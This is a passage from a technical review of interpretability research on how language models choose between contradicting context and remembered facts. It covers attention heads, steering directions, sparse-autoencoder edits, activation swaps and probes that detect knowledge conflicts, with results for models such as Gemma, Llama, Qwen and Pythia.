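A head's effect depends on the kind of fact, which is one reason to doubt that "memory heads" and "context heads" have fixed jobs. The memory head that Yu and colleagues found promotes geographic terms in particular, and its effect did not generalise well beyond capitals. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that pushed the model towards the context when the answer was a place and towards memory when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so researchers who looked only at averages would have dismissed it.

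A head can also change sides when the fact stays the same and only the wording of the contradiction changes. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* reports this for Gemma-2b, a model with about 2 billion weights, and questions about capitals. The researchers removed one head at a time and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. These are the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer when the contradiction was a single sentence:

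| Head removed | Context answer, one sentence | Memory answer, one sentence | Context answer, passage | Memory answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

All four heads suppressed the context's answer when the context was a one-sentence contradiction, but the last two supported it when the context was a coherent passage making the same false claim. Pandere and colleagues found that heads keep their roles, but they compared base and tuned models on the same type of conflict rather than one model on different types, so their finding doesn't contradict this one.

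The researchers explain the switching with a small theoretical model, a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. It has to learn two tasks. In the first, it is given a subject and must produce the associated fact. In the second, it must detect that a trigger word has occurred before and repeat whatever followed it, which is how a model would copy "Google" in the iPhone prompt.

The first layer's head tells each position which word came before it. The second layer's head then looks for two things at once. It gives an attention score of $C_1$ to a word that followed the trigger and $C_2$ to a subject. It copies the former into the output with strength $C_3$ and writes the fact associated with the latter with strength $C_4$. Softmax makes attention weights proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so when a prompt contains both, the model gives the remembered answer if

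$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and otherwise copies. One head does both jobs, and the input determines which one an observer sees. The researchers also show that ordinary training can produce such a head, although their proof assumes that the first layer has already learned its part and uses a simplified form of attention. It shows that mixed heads can arise for simple reasons, not that the heads in Gemma-2b arose this way.

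The theory also suggests why several helpful interventions can undo one another. Once the first head is gone, the second can no longer find the word to copy and only recalls facts. Because the second head looked like a context head earlier, someone might remove it too, which destroys the recall. Something similar happened in Gemma-2b. After the model read a coherent false passage, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised this to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

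Researchers can still control a model through such heads. The researchers' method, JuICE, uses only heads whose effect has the same direction in every type of conflict they tried. It runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of them. This raised Gemma-2b's average rate of true answers after a coherent false passage from 0.2% to 73.4% across six kinds of fact. A version with only one run reached 52.7%. The method selected its heads using four examples about capitals, and the same heads also worked for athletes, authors and companies. So some heads have a reasonably general effect, though the most influential ones in a given test may not.

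### When both answers are in the weights

If competition between answers is a general feature of these networks, it should also appear when the weights hold two versions of a fact and the prompt contradicts neither. *Where Knowledge Collides* tests this with short biographies of 2,000 invented people, 1,000 of whom have a second biography that changes one detail, such as their university. For each of four models (GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B), the researchers trained one copy on all the biographies and another on a version of the data without the contradictions.

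They then used the logit lens to compare how uncertain the two copies were at each layer, as measured by entropy. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and higher when several tokens share it. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the entropy of both copies fell together through the middle of the network. From layer 40 on, it kept falling in the consistent copy but rose in the contradictory one. The other three models showed the same pattern. The contradictory copy seems to settle on one answer before a competing answer gains probability in the last few layers.

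To test which parts cause the outcome, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. They inserted the output of a single attention layer from the consistent copy into the contradictory one. In OPT-2.7B this switched the answer in up to 67% of cases with invented people and 30% with real facts. In GPT-2 XL the figures were 21% and 14%. The layers with the greatest effect were always among the last few.

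Choosing 30 heads for each case worked much better. The researchers borrowed JuICE to do this, and it switched 84% to 99% of answers about invented people and 48% to 78% of those about real facts. But the best heads differed from case to case. Between 5 and 27 heads, depending on the model, were among the top contributors in at least half of all cases, and patching these switched only 3% to 29% of answers about real facts.

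They conclude that a dedicated circuit for settling conflicts is unlikely. Different heads seem to retrieve different pieces of knowledge, and the strongest signal determines the answer. Their search was fairly coarse, so a shared mechanism could still exist. But the result fits what Campregher and colleagues found for conflicts with the context, where the important heads also varied with the kind of answer. Adjusting a few heads would therefore probably not fix all conflicts.

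### What the training data determine

Differences in training data may explain why one model develops a certain way of resolving conflicts and another does not. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained small transformers with 26 million weights on an artificial language in which they controlled the relevant statistics.

For example, each document might contain several statements that Anna lives in Rome, then one that she lives in Oslo, and finally a question about where she lives. The correct answer is always both the latest and the least frequent, so a model could learn either "choose the latest" or "choose the rarest" and be right every time. Because the facts change with every document, the model has no stable facts to store in its weights, so the conflict is within the context rather than between context and memory.

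All 75 training runs reached an accuracy of at least 99.9%. To find out which rule a model had learned, Liao and Liang changed all but one of the mentions of Rome to Oslo, which made Rome the rarest answer while keeping Oslo the latest. In one configuration, this change shifted the model towards the old answer in 10%, 48% and 98% of documents in three runs that differed only in their random seed. In 13 of the 25 configurations, the gap between runs was more than 30 percentage points.

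The number of times the old value occurred did affect how quickly the models learned to look up the right fact. With 3 occurrences, they took on average between about 4,200 and 6,100 training steps, depending on the seed. With 8 they took between about 700 and 1,200, and with 16 about 400. Before that, many of them relied on a shortcut, copying whatever stood at a fixed distance from the end of the document. When Liao and Liang applied their test at that stage, the results of 32 runs strongly suggested that the models preferred the more frequent value, although these models could not yet look up a fact at all.

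It's hard to say how far this extends to large models and real text. The two rules always agreed in the training documents, but they will sometimes disagree in real ones. Still, when the training data fit more than one rule, two models with the same data and the same accuracy may resolve a conflict by different rules. Some of the differences between the heads of Pythia, Gemma and Llama may therefore be due only to chance during training.

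### Which parts of the account hold across models

The most consistent finding is that one answer becomes stronger than the other late in the network. This happens in GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, in the four models with contradictory weights, and in the second half of all 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues examined. But nearly all of this evidence comes from the logit lens, which detects an answer only once it is in a form that the final matrix can decode.

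Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion weights a few worked examples of an unknown arithmetic operation, one of which followed the wrong rule. They read the models' internal vectors with the logit lens and with probes, small classifiers that learn to detect a property from a model's activations. The probes found both the right and the wrong rule in early and middle layers, but the lens showed almost no preference for either until the late layers. The conflict can thus begin well before the late layers, where the model forms its answer and the logit lens first shows the two rules competing.

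Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed that attention plays a larger role than MLPs at the last position in Pythia-6.9B, as it does in GPT-2. *Where Knowledge Collides* reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL for conflicts within the weights. MLPs may still be important, since they may help retrieve the fact before any attention head moves it. Most of the interventions targeted only attention heads.

The claims about individual heads have held up less well. In several model families, changing a few specific heads strongly affects which answer the model gives, while changing random heads does not. But which heads matter depends on the model, the kind of fact and how the prompt states the contradiction. The best-known "factual" heads turned out to suppress copying whether or not the copied answer is true. The largest models in these experiments have 8 billion weights, so it is unknown whether the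 choice in much larger models depends on a few heads or many.

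## Internal directions that control the choice between context and memory

Which attention heads matter depends on the fact and the wording, but all heads write to the same residual stream. Some researchers therefore look in the stream itself for a quantity that reflects which source the model will follow, whichever heads produced it. They usually look for a direction, a vector $s$ of length 1 with as many entries as the stream's own vector $h$. The dot product

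$$z = s^\top h$$

gives the coordinate of $h$ along that direction. If the direction is a good one, this single number might be high when the model follows its context and low when it answers from memory.

The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on two groups of prompts, average each group's activations at the last token, and subtract one average from the other. Alternatively, an optimiser can search for a direction that has the desired effect on the answers.

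Researchers then test the direction in several ways, including decoding and steering. Decoding means computing $z$ for new prompts and checking whether it separates the two groups. If it does, the information is present, but the later layers may not use it. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations. If the answers change, the later layers do respond to the direction. However, the researcher chooses the multiple, which may take the activations to values that never occur in normal use.

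A swap replaces the coordinate $z$ in one run with its value from a matched run and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. It gives better evidence of what the model normally does, because the model itself produced the inserted value. The combined vector may still be unusual, so researchers compare the swap's effect with that of swaps along other directions.

### A direction learned from explicit instructions

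Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, used prompts that specify whether the model should follow the context or its memory. One prompt contains the claim that the capital of France is London, an instruction to ignore the context, and a question about the capital of France. A second prompt is the same except that the instruction is to use only the context. The correct answer is Paris for the first prompt and London for the second. Pair accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the model answers both prompts correctly, so a model that always follows the context scores zero.

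The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples of this task, then used activation patching to find which layers affected the choice of source. They took the attention outputs at the last token from one version of a prompt and inserted them into the run on the other version. Replacing the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the answer. When the patch switched the model towards the context, the context's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to pass on which source to use, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer.

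MLPs had little direct effect at this position. In a related test, the researchers tried to transplant a remembered answer from one question to another. Replacing the MLP outputs in every layer gave that answer a probability of at most 54%, while replacing the attention outputs in seven layers gave it 86%.

They then searched for a direction $u$ in the residual stream after layer 16. With $h_t$ as the vector in the run they altered and $h_s$ as the vector in its twin, the swap is

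$$\tilde{h}_t = (I - uu^\top)\,h_t + uu^\top h_s$$

The first term is $h_t$ without its component along $u$, and the second is the twin's component along $u$. The optimiser adjusted only $u$, not the model's weights, until the swap made the model give the twin's answer.

To steer the model, the researchers deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the coordinate along this direction to 6 for "use the context" or −6 for "use memory". The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no fine-tuning on the task and saw no examples, reached 73% with the same direction, far better than it did with written instructions.

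Steering the base model without examples gave 0%, which the researchers attribute to the fact that it was not trained to follow instructions. With ten worked examples in the prompt, the steered base model did better than the steered fine-tuned model. Steering worked poorly in a fine-tuned version of the base model, perhaps because its weights differed most from those of the model in which the researchers found $u$.

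These results suggest that fine-tuning did not create the direction. They are weaker evidence that models normally use it, because the optimiser selected $u$ for its effect on answers. Further evidence that they do is that, when the prompt did contain an instruction, more accurate versions of the model showed a larger difference in $z$ between the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908. That correlation comes from only a handful of versions, but Minder and colleagues found similar ones, above 0.87, in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

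Each of those models needed its own direction and its own settings. Gemma's settings were 150 for context and −100 for memory, but these values can't be compared with those of other models. Steering worked better when the model could copy its answer from the context than when it had to work it out, for example when the context said that 5 + 1 = 8 and the question asked for (5 + 1)/2.

### Editing many small features

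A single direction may mix the choice of source with unrelated information. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, tried to avoid this with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates an activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

Each feature $f_i$ is a direction, $z_i$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant vector. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

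The SpARE method first sorts conflict prompts by whether the model followed the context or its memory. It selects the features whose strengths are most informative about that outcome and labels each a context feature or a memory feature, depending on which outcome it is more active in. To steer the model towards memory, it subtracts from context features, by no more than their current strength, and raises memory features to the average level they had when the model used memory. A multiplier then scales the whole edit. In Gemma-2-9B, SpARE used fewer than 0.05% of the features in the six layers it edited.

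On NQ-Swap, the altered set of search questions, it changed the share of each answer as follows:

| Model | Memory answer, unedited | Memory answer, steered to memory | Context answer, unedited | Context answer, steered to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 26.6% | 47.5% | 42.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 22.2% | 43.8% | 41.7% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26.3% | 44.1% | 46.0% | 73.8% |

As in the experiments on attention heads, promoting the context's answer was easier than promoting the remembered one. All three models gave the remembered answer less than half the time, even when steered towards memory. SpARE's advantage over prompting was modest in Llama3-8B, where prompting with a few examples that used the desired source produced the remembered answer 43.7% of the time and the context's answer 73.4% of the time.

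Zhao and colleagues found that they had to remove one source's features and add the other's at the same time. Only adding features gave worse results than no edit, and when they only removed features, the model never gave either answer. They take this as a sign that SpARE removes what drives the original choice. But the edit may have damaged the model's ability to answer, so this result doesn't show that the features are specific to choosing a source.

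### Swapping values between matched prompts

In both studies, the researchers set the strength of the final intervention themselves. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* tests whether naturally occurring values also affect the choice. It pairs a high-authority prompt, "The grass is definitely purple", with a low-authority one, "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". Both prompts end with a question about the colour of grass, and the researchers compare the model's logits for twelve colours. The false claim is the same in both, so any difference in the answers comes from how the prompt presents it.

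The researchers found their direction with prompts in which the context and the model's memory agree. If $\mu_H$ and $\mu_L$ are the average activations for high- and low-authority prompts at a given layer, the authority vector is

$$d = \mu_H - \mu_L, \qquad s = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Both groups of prompts support the same answers, so $d$ cannot simply represent a preference for the context's answer over the remembered one.

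The first experiment used the vector $d$ for steering. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, adding $4d$ to low-authority prompts raised the context-following rate from 0.14 to 0.76, and subtracting $3d$ from high-authority prompts lowered it from 0.90 to 0.06. A random vector of the same length had a smaller effect. But $d$ is the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, so adding $4d$ moves the activation four times as far as the change in wording typically does. The layers after 21 clearly respond to this direction, but the ordinary variation along it might be too small to affect whether the model follows the context.

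The swap tests this by giving a low-authority prompt the coordinate of its high-authority twin:

$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s$$

The researchers also did the reverse. A swap in one layer had a limited effect, so they repeated it in eight layers. They then measured how much of the difference in context following had gone:

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

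Here $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the original context-following rates, $p_{L \leftarrow H}$ is the rate for low-authority prompts that received high-authority values, and $p_{H \leftarrow L}$ is the rate for the reverse.

This measure is easy to misread because it adds the changes in both groups' rates before dividing by the original gap. A gap closure of 1 means that both groups now follow the context equally often. If the swap transferred the whole effect of authority, the two groups would trade rates and the result would be 2. For example, if the rates start at 0.14 and 0.90 and the swaps move them to 0.40 and 0.64, the changes add up to 0.52. Dividing by the original gap of 0.76 gives 0.68, although each group has moved only about a third of the way to the other's original rate.

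The actual gap closure in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.68. The mediation index is half of that, 0.34, and is the better estimate of how much of authority's effect passes through these coordinates. Gap closure was 0.56 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.30 in OLMo-2-7B, so their mediation indices are 0.28 and 0.15. According to the paper's abstract, the swaps reproduce 30–68% of the shift, but these percentages are gap closures, which are twice the average distance that the groups moved.

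Swaps along random directions had almost no effect. A harder test used control directions that resemble the real variation in the model's activations. Qwen's authority direction had a clearly larger effect than these controls too. But the best of one set of these controls had about a third of the authority direction's effect in Llama and nearly half in OLMo, and another kind of control came even closer to matching it. The evidence that authority plays a specific role is therefore much stronger in Qwen.

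Adding more directions seemed to account for most of the remaining effect, though not because the added directions represent authority in particular. On held-out colour facts, the mediation index in Qwen was 0.33 with one direction, 0.69 with two and 0.84 with four. When the researchers shuffled the labels for high and low authority and derived the directions again, the shuffled versions did at least as well in all 99 attempts with two directions and in 66 of 99 with four. The added directions do influence the answer, but they came from prompts with a conflict, so they may partly reflect which answer the model is about to give.

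### Directions that do not carry over to other facts

On the colour questions, a direction learned from one kind of cue often worked for others. For example, steering with a direction learned from "definitely" and "unverified rumor" also affected prompts that varied the credibility of the source, the evidence cited or the degree of consensus. Statements of personal confidence were an exception. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered Qwen's context-following rate by only about 0.01, and the direction learned from that contrast had little effect anywhere.

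Directions carried over much less well to other kinds of fact. The researchers built a second task about what objects are made of, and measured the gap closure in Qwen for each combination:

| Direction learned from | Tested on colours | Tested on materials |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Materials | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The 0.74 differs from 0.68 because it comes from a separate run. The colour direction was barely more useful on materials than the best control direction, which achieved 0.04. The materials direction had a real but smaller effect on colours.

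The coordinates measured along the directions were easier to reuse. Inserting coordinates from colour prompts along the materials direction gave a gap closure of 0.68 on materials. Inserting the average coordinate for high or low authority worked about as well, so the exact value for each prompt hardly mattered. The two tasks seem to use a similar scale for authority, but along different directions.

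A third experiment, using facts about states and countries, shows that a direction can transfer almost perfectly for decoding and still have almost no causal effect. A direction learned from one set of facts identified high-authority prompts in the other with an AUROC of at least 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 means that every positive case ranks above every negative one. Authority changed the model's context-following rate by 0.45 for countries and 0.49 for states. Yet when the researchers swapped values along the direction learned from the other set, in each of Qwen's 28 layers in turn, the largest effects were 0.014 and 0.038.

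This comparison is somewhat unfair because the colour experiments needed swaps in eight layers, while these swapped one layer at a time. Swaps in several layers might have had a larger effect. But the same experiment also provides evidence that doesn't depend on swaps. Adding redundant sentences to the prompts, such as statements that each place is itself, reduced the effect of authority on context following to 0.12 for countries and 0.07 for states, while about 90% of the difference in the activations remained. The activations still reflected how authoritative the claim was, but this had much less influence on the model's answer.

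The distinction matters for any tool that reads a model's activations, including the probes that detect conflicts. A good reading shows what an observer can learn from the activations, but only an intervention, or a change in behaviour like this one, shows what the model does with the information.

### Whether training builds a new mechanism

The direction that Minder and colleagues found in a fine-tuned model also worked in models without that fine-tuning, which suggests that training can use something already in the model. Gupta and Gupta (2026) tested this idea in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* by training one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in nine separate ways.

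They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and training favours those that score better than the rest of the group.

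The researchers then gave the models false statements that contradicted facts they had learned. They counted the replies that gave either the context's answer or the memorized one, and measured the share that gave the context's answer, which is 1 minus the memorization ratio. This share was 55.8% for the starting model and between 56.3% and 59.5% for the five versions of GRPO. SFT on examples of conflicts raised it to 62.0% and DPO to 64.6%. On questions of the kind used in its training, DPO raised the share much more, from 58.6% to 96.4%.

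The GRPO result leaves open whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its context. Only one of the five versions directly rewarded the context's answer. For 61% of the training questions, all the sampled answers earned the same reward, so those questions provided no training signal.

Gupta and Gupta tested whether the better models relied on new components by switching off each of the 336 attention heads in turn in six of the nine trained models. In all six, at least seven of the eight most important heads were the same as in the starting model. None of the eight was among the most important heads for a plain recall task, so they are not heads that matter for every task. Pandere and colleagues likewise found that instruction tuning preserved most of the important heads.

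Before any training, the researchers had also computed a direction in the starting model by subtracting its average activation when it followed memory from its average when it followed the context. They subtracted this direction from the trained models and, for comparison, a random vector of the same length. The DPO model gave the context's answer on 42.5% of all test questions with the direction subtracted, compared with 70.1% with the random vector subtracted. For the model with SFT on conflicts, the rates were 26.7% and 67.2%.

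These effects are large, but subtracting the direction also made the replies less decisive. In the DPO model, 41% of replies were not clearly one answer or the other, compared with 27% for the random vector. Such replies can also distort the results: one suppression effect appeared to be 4 percentage points when the researchers initially left them out, but it was 16 with a fixed set of questions.

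Adding the direction to the untrained model, a gentler test, raised context following from 46.7% to 56.9% on 137 questions, while DPO raised it to 75.9%. Steering recovered 35% of DPO's gain without training and hardly affected the model's scores on general knowledge tests. Stronger steering recovered 40% but disturbed the model's predictions more than the researchers considered acceptable.

The audit provides good evidence that SFT and DPO draw on components that were already important. New components could also contribute, since steering reproduced only about a third of DPO's gain. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the mechanism may not come from pretraining.

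### One knob or several

If a model has one general control for choosing between context and memory, a direction found with one kind of conflict should work for others. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, provide the broadest evidence that this can happen. They averaged a model's activations for questions alone, subtracted the average for the same questions preceded by a false passage, and added multiples of the difference to its activations at a single layer.

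In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the direction was learned from NQ-Swap and applied to other datasets without adjustment. It raised the share of remembered answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, but raised it only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact. Pushing the model the opposite way, towards the context, raised its score from 62% to 82% on a test with deliberately false retrieved documents. This also improved scores on several tests of memory for long conversations and of following instructions, mostly by a few points.

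It is less clear that the direction represents a choice between sources. One group of prompts had a passage and the other did not, so the difference between them also reflects the presence of extra text. Lou and colleagues checked this by learning directions from other kinds of passage. On ParaConflict, a direction learned from irrelevant passages raised remembered answers from 15.9% to 74.0%, compared with 86.5% for one learned from contradictory passages, so most of the effect there did not depend on learning the direction from a conflict. When no passage contradicted the model, steering also reduced accuracy on questions it had answered perfectly, by 2 to 19 percentage points towards memory and by 8 to 15 towards context. Lou and colleagues describe the direction as "a useful control axis rather than a complete mechanism".

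A model can also have more than one direction that controls this choice. Gupta and Gupta compared their direction, which separates prompts by the answer the model chose, with one that separates prompts by whether they contain a passage. The two were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.15. In three of four tests, each on a 1.5- or 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one direction kept its effect when the researchers removed the other.

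Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, object more fundamentally that a single axis gives one number, which can represent the balance between two sources but not how much each contributes. A middle value might mean that the model is using both sources or neither. They therefore learned two perpendicular directions, one for context and one for memory, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The final answer lay more along the context direction when the sources conflicted and more along the memory direction when they agreed.

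Islam and colleagues adjusted both coordinates in Llama, which reduced the number of replies that another model classified as hallucinated from 243 to 193 out of 450. This shows that two directions can be useful for longer answers that combine information from context and memory. It is only weak evidence against using a single axis for the Poland prompt, where the model has to name one city and only the balance between context and memory matters.

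The successful transfer in Lou and colleagues and the poor transfer between colours and materials are the hardest results to reconcile. The two studies looked for different things, since authority is only one of many influences on the choice between context and memory. Both results could hold if a prompt's authority affects a shared control through a different pathway for each kind of fact.

They also used different tests. Suppose the direction that works for materials has a cosine of 0.3 with the one learned from colours. A push of 5 units along the colour direction also moves the activation 1.5 units along the materials direction, which may be enough to change the answer. A swap of natural size, say 1 unit, moves it only 0.3 units. Steering can therefore succeed with a direction that is only roughly right, so transfer under steering is weak evidence that two tasks share a mechanism.

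Minder and colleagues also used fixed values rather than swaps when they tested their direction on other datasets. These experiments are strong evidence that one direction can push a model towards either context or memory on many tasks. When researchers swapped natural values between prompts, the directions that mattered were largely specific to the kind of fact. There is thus better evidence that a single direction can control a model's choice than that models normally use one to choose. Swapping natural values along one fixed direction across many kinds of fact would test this more directly.

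## Detecting a conflict from the model's internal activations

An observer can detect a conflict if the activations contain information about it, even if later layers do not use that information. With a reliable detector, a system could warn the user or look for a second source before the model writes its answer.

"Detecting a conflict" can mean noticing that the context contradicts the model's memory, predicting which of the two the model will follow, or identifying which of them an answer came from. Each aim needs its own training examples. If a model always follows its context, there may be many examples of conflicts but none of the model following its memory, so a predictor of which one it will follow can't be trained.

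### Building a probe

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier like the one Jiao and colleagues used to find competing rules. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama3-8B, mainly with NQ-Swap, a dataset that pairs each original passage with a copy that has a substituted answer. They labelled the original "no conflict" and the copy "conflict".

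They run the model on both prompts and record its activations at the last position, where it is about to produce the first token of the answer. Logistic regression turns the recorded vector $h$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{conflict} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^\top h}}$$

In Llama3-8B, $h$ has 4,096 entries and $w$ has one weight for each. Training adjusts $w$ until the probability is high for the conflict prompts and low for the others. The language model doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues trained separate probes for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at every layer, or 96 probes for a model with 32 layers. They repeated each training run with 20 random seeds and averaged the results.

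A probe has so many weights that it can fit accidental patterns in its training examples, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on new questions. Both versions of a question also need to be in the same set, either training or test. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its analysis split NQ-Swap at random, so an original passage could be in the training set while its near-identical copy, with the opposite label, was in the test set. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe was right only 24% of the time, far below chance. When Yen kept the pairs together, it was right 56% of the time. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by using different questions for training and testing.

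### Where the signal appears

In the first layers of Llama3-8B, the probes did no better than chance. Accuracy rose from about layer 8, peaked at about 90% near layer 14, and then declined slightly. After the peak, probes on the attention and MLP outputs did clearly worse than probes on the residual stream, which suggests that later blocks add little new information about the conflict. Llama2-7B showed the same pattern on NQ-Swap and two other datasets. In their paper on SpARE, Zhao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in Gemma-2-9B.

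Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Llama3-8B and reached about 80% at layer 13. The signal's location therefore seems fairly reliable, but 90% may be near the upper end of what the method achieves.

Conflicts may be easier to detect from attention maps, which record how strongly each position attends to the others, than from the residual stream at the last position. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) compares several conflict predictors for Llama2-7B. Predictors that used the hidden state scored 76.5% at layer 16 and 73.2% at the last layer, while one that used attention maps scored 84.7%. However, the attention predictor used maps from all 32 layers, so it may have scored higher because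 it had more data rather than because attention is more informative.

Zhao and colleagues trained probes to predict which source the model would follow, using only prompts with a conflict, grouped by the model's answer. Accuracy peaked at about layer 16, about two layers later than for the probes that detect conflict. The researchers conclude that the model selects a source after it detects the conflict. This fits the patching experiments by Minder and colleagues, in which layers 12 to 16 of a closely related model transmitted the choice of source. But a two-layer gap is weak evidence for that order, because the two sets of probes were trained on different examples, and a probe's accuracy depends on how hard its task is as well as on when the information arrives.

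Zhao and colleagues also found a difference that can be seen without training a probe. From about layer 20 to layer 30, the residual stream was more skewed when the model followed the context than when it followed its memory. They measured this with kurtosis, the Hoyer index and the Gini index, all of which are higher when a few entries of a vector are much larger than the rest. For example, the vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) have the same length, but the second is far more concentrated. The overall size of the activations hardly differed between the two groups, and the attention and MLP outputs showed no such pattern.

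It isn't clear what causes the skew. The skew appears after the probes can predict the source, in layers where the model is forming its answer. Perhaps the model is more certain of a name it can copy from the passage, and the skew reflects that certainty rather than the choice between sources.

### Where an answer came from

Tighidet and colleagues built probes that also predict the source, but with a wider range of facts and a harder test. Their prompts give a false statement and then the beginning of the same statement again: "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. Elvis Presley is a citizen of". They label the prompt "context" if the model continues with "Japan" and "memory" if it gives its closed-book answer. They discard all other replies.

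The facts were divided into eight groups, such as geography, religion and media, and each probe was tested on a group that was missing from its training data. The best probe was right 87% of the time, using Pythia-1.4B's activations at layer 15, at the last token of the repeated relation ("is a citizen of"). Probes at the false name, which comes before the second sentence, also did better than chance.

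The 87% figure is imprecise. The models seldom answered from memory, so the researchers discarded most of the "context" examples to balance the two groups, leaving about 2,000 of roughly 10,000 prompts. Accuracy varied across random selections, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points.

As a control, Tighidet and colleagues trained probes on the first token of the prompt. These scored about 50%, as expected, because activations at that token cannot contain information about the false claim that comes later. But in the same experiments, subjects were more common in the Pile when the model answered from memory than when it followed the context. A probe could therefore learn to predict "memory" for well-known subjects without detecting the choice itself. The first-token control could miss this because the first token is often only part of a name. A stricter control would train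 probes at the end of the subject's first mention, where the model has processed the whole name but not yet the false claim.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) argue against training probes on conflicts. If the model can draw on both its training and its input, a probe may learn how the model resolves a conflict rather than where its answer came from. Their dataset, AttriWiki, therefore gives the model only one usable source at a time.

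The researchers started with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and picked out names of people, places and other things. For each name, they tried three prompts to see whether the model could recall it without the passage. If any prompt worked, they treated the name as known and had GPT-4o-mini remove it from the passage, so that the model could only supply it from memory. If none worked, they left the name in and removed a different one. Each passage ended with a cue like "The country is called". This gave between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

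Brink and colleagues read the activations after the model had begun to answer, either at the first token it generated or at the last token of the name. Their main probe is a logistic regression on a weighted average of all layers, with the weights learned in training. Its macro-F1 was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Macro-F1 reflects both misses and false alarms and weights the two classes equally.

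The probe's high accuracy on two other question sets is weak evidence that it transfers, because a probe that output "context" whenever the prompt contained a passage, and "memory" otherwise, would have scored 100% on both. The correct label is always "context" on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage, and always "memory" on WebQuestions, which has no passages. The probe was right in 92% to 99.6% of cases on SQuAD and in 95.5% to 99.6% on WebQuestions.

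To test whether the probe only detects the presence of a passage, Brink and colleagues paired facts the model knew with unrelated passages. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it does not rely on that alone. When the unrelated passage happened to contain the right answer, the probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.54, close to chance. The probes apparently learned, in part, to detect whether the answer appears in the prompt. Some of the attributions counted as errors could be correct, though, because the model may have copied the answer from the passage.

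The most relevant test used the conflict prompts of Tighidet and colleagues. The table gives the macro-F1 of both methods on three models:

| Model | Trained on conflicts (Tighidet and colleagues) | Trained without conflicts (Brink and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The probe trained without any conflicts did better on all three, which supports the case for training on one source at a time. But it did much worse here than on AttriWiki. The source of an answer is apparently harder to identify when the model's training and its input both supply one, which is when a user would most want to know the source.

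### Following a conflict through a long answer

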